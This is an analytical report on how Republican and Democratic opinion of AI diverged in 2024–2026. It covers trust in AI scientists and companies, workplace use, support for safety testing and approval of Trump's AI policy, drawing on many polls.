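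### AI scientists compared with climate scientists

The most careful comparison with climate change is *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025). Members of a probability-based panel rated scientists on 13 statements, such as whether they are trustworthy, share the respondent's values or cause unintended consequences. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

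| Scientists | Survey | Liberals' average minus conservatives' | Variation explained by ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | November 2023 | 1.32 | 31% |
| In general | February 2025 | 0.85 | 17% |
| AI | February 2024 | 0.48 | 7% |
| AI | February 2025 | 0.28 | 2% |

People rated AI scientists lowest of the three groups of scientists, but their ideology barely predicted that rating. Ideology and choice of news outlets together explained 49% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, but only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. Ideology also did not predict support for federal funding of AI research after the researchers controlled for how people rated the scientists.

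Walter concludes in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI has not become politicised, "at least not yet". The caution is sensible because liberals viewed AI scientists more favourably in both years, so the narrowing of the gap from 0.48 to 0.28 could have been a step towards agreement or the start of a reversal like the one in Pew's question. The later survey also took place a few weeks after Trump returned to office, and it asked about scientists, whom people may judge differently from the companies selling AI.

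### AI at work

People's experience of AI doesn't seem to be dividing by party. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in a Gallup panel of American workers used AI frequently at work in early 2026. An earlier version of the paper gives 27.8% and 22.5% for late 2025, so use rose at about the same rate in both parties.

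When the researchers compared people with similar education, the gap in AI use between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Among people who also shared an occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more. Democrats are more likely to have jobs where AI is useful, and party itself seems to have little to do with whether people use it.

Bloom and Makridis found no clear party gap in the perceived risk of losing a job to AI through 2025, but they found a gap of 4.2 points in early 2026. They suggest that the parties' beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than circumstances can explain. That is plausible, but it rests on a single quarter of data.

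The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found a much larger gap at about the same time. Among employed people, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or hours because of AI. Worry may divide the parties more than estimates of risk do because it can include a general feeling about where the country is heading.

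### Support for rules

The parties agree most when a pollster describes a specific safety rule. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey found no gap between the parties on a bill requiring safety tests. In the same survey, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act after reading arguments from both sides. The act would protect employees of AI companies who report dangers to the government.

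The parties differ more on whether the government has done enough. In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought it had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans who want safety tests may be more reluctant than Democrats to fault a Republican administration for not requiring them. The 19-point gap on "stricter" regulation in October's Reuters/Ipsos poll may have the same cause, since "stricter" means stricter than what Trump has done.

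Even where the gap between the parties is larger, most Republicans favour more action. Most Republicans also side with most Democrats on data centres. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building one in their community, while 18% of Republicans supported it. Among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 42% were opposed and 25% were in favour. By contrast, most Republicans disagree with most Democrats about whether global warming has begun.

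AI also divides the parties less than related subjects do. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), compared concern about the environmental effects of several industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

### Trust in AI companies and the government

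Trust in AI companies split by party between 2024 and 2026. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in both years, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Over that period, the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

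Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of one point. Its products are similar to OpenAI's, but it has clashed with the Trump administration over military use of its technology. This suggests that people are partly judging how close each company is to Trump, because Anthropic should have benefited too if Republicans were simply warming to AI.

Opinions of AI executives fit this reading. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that Elon Musk's net favourability was -20 points among all Americans but +31 among Republicans. Less political figures don't get such a reaction, and most people did not know who Sam Altman (65%) or Dario Amodei (83%) was.

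Confidence in the government changed even more. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The gap between the parties shifted by 29 points and reversed, as would happen if people were answering about the president. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, most Democrats again doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

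### Approval of Trump's handling of AI

*Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page summary of a survey in which 1,007 likely voters answered questions about both AI safety and Trump on 15 and 16 September 2026. It names neither a pollster nor a sponsor. The source is probably the AI Policy Institute, whose June survey had the same sample size and an almost identical description of its web panels and weighting, but this is only a guess.

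| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% | 25 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 4% | 77% | 73 points |

The margin of error on a gap between the parties in a poll this size is about seven points, so they may not differ at all on safety. They clearly differ on Trump's AI policy, but Democrats approved of it at exactly the same rate as his presidency as a whole, so they are probably not judging the policy separately.

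Only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's AI policy, but 42% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 69% approved, which is not far below his overall rating. Many Republicans have apparently not yet connected AI with the president.

Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI has probably risen among Americans overall, but only the UMass Poll shows this with a repeated question. The share who thought he had handled AI poorly rose from 50% in March to 57% in September. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found 47% disapproval with 22% unsure, while EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 56% disapproval among registered voters in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll. Figures from different polls can't be combined into a trend because the polls treat people without an opinion differently.

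Putting a politician's name in a question can create a partisan gap almost by itself. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight subjects. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Two polls in mid-September 2026 found opposite party preferences on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* said Democrats had "a significant advantage". Rasmussen surveyed 1,074 likely voters but makes the party figures available only to subscribers.

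The disagreement is smaller than it appears in the headlines. The two-point lead in the Times/Siena poll is within the margin of error, so the result is effectively a tie.

Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The Times/Siena poll came out on 15 September, and Rasmussen interviewed people on 16, 17 and 20 September. AI news was turbulent that month, with company leaders calling for a slowdown and Trump attacking "doomers" online. Opinion on AI can change quickly. Navigator Research found that Republicans' favourable and unfavourable views of AI were almost even in September, but favourable views led by 15 points in early October, a 16-point swing. If each survey included about 350 Republicans, a change of more than about 14 points would be unlikely to be chance, so this swing, which is only slightly larger, is probably real.

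Wording is at least as good an explanation. Four polls with published figures show how much the result depends on the options:

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, same or unsure | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
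| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

Three of the four results are close to even, excluding people without a preference. The Democrats did best in Navigator's poll, where the alternative was "Trump and Republicans". Including an unpopular president in the Republican option probably reduced support for it. A Rasmussen question that brought Trump to mind could have had the same effect.

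The tie is the more surprising of the two September results. In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy by seven points and the deficit by ten, so a Democratic lead on AI would have fit that pattern. Republicans may have done better on AI because many voters were unsure where either party stood. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

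### What party leaders are telling voters

Voters divided on climate change when they heard their own party's leaders disagree with the other party's. On AI, the clearest message comes from Trump. Fortune reports that he opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

His policies have mostly been voluntary. On 2 June he signed an executive order that made a voluntary request of AI developers, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. At a White House summit at the end of September, he argued that companies should "self-regulate", and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported in December that six companies had since agreed to hire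 outside auditors by the end of the year. A Republican voter could take the Accord as a sign that safety matters or that laws are unnecessary.

Other Republicans have openly disagreed with him. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that Florida governor Ron DeSantis opposed Trump's attempt to override state AI laws and pushed unsuccessfully for an AI "bill of rights". The administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large" don't believe that no regulation is the best outcome. Josh Hawley, whose attack on AI did well in the Institute for Family Studies' survey, is another Republican critic.

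Democrats have criticised Trump more than they have agreed on an alternative. Rothschild calls them "all over the map".

The evidence from Congress is also mixed. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium on state AI laws. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the whistleblower bill with the Democrat Chris Coons. But Democrats lead two of the three major bills on advanced AI that Transformer described in December 2026, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer. If voters come to see such bills as Democratic, Republican support for testing could fall, as it did for climate policy after 1997.

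Most of the president's own voters do not yet know his position. In the September poll, 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were unsure. A week after his June order took a voluntary approach, most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey still preferred compulsory government review of advanced models. Many had probably not heard of the order, so the result does not show whether their support would survive months of campaigning.

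### Sorting or reaction to the president

Set against the six signs from climate change, AI looks like an issue at an early stage:

| Sign on climate change | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Party leaders publicly take opposing sides | Partly, because Republicans disagree among themselves and Democrats have no common policy |
| Strong partisans move apart | Probably, at least on worry |
| One party comes to distrust the news coverage | Unknown, because pollsters have not tracked it by party |
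| The parties disagree about basic facts, with informed voters furthest apart | A gap on how serious the risks are, but no evidence that informed voters lead it |
| Less informed voters follow | No evidence yet |
| The gap survives changes of president | Untested since the recent gap appeared |

There is a good case that most of this partisan difference is an ordinary reaction to whoever is in power. Republicans were more worried about AI and less confident in regulation when Biden was president, and Democrats are now that Trump is. Approval of Trump's AI policy mainly reflects opinion of Trump himself. Even Republicans' distrust of AI companies could have fallen because of which companies befriended him. On this view, Republicans would become more worried again under a Democratic president.

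That explanation fits Republicans better than Democrats. Three quarters of the rise in Democratic concern between 2021 and 2025 came by 2023, while Biden was president, so that part of the rise was not a reaction to a Republican White House. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause, since concern rose in both parties. The later rise among liberals could be a reaction to Trump, but questions about extinction and the seriousness of AI's risks don't mention him or the government.

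Some researchers think AI opinion has already begun to divide by party. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study of whom people expect to win and lose from AI. Optimists favoured policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining, and people's views of AI correlated closely with their existing political preferences. But a single survey can't show that this correlation is growing stronger. People who favour government help for workers would probably apply that view to any new technology, with or without guidance from a party.

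There is better evidence that the parties differ over how worried to be about AI than that they differ over what the law should require. Climate opinion suggests that a divide over the law could still develop, because Republicans once supported limits on pollution by large margins. Republican leaders could also use the parties' differences over China to argue against AI laws.

Pollsters could find out how fragile the agreement on testing is without waiting for a new president. They could ask Republicans whether they support compulsory safety tests, after telling a random half that Trump prefers voluntary ones. With about 350 Republicans in each half, the poll would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 60%. A fall that large would mean today's agreement depends heavily on most Republicans not knowing Trump's position.
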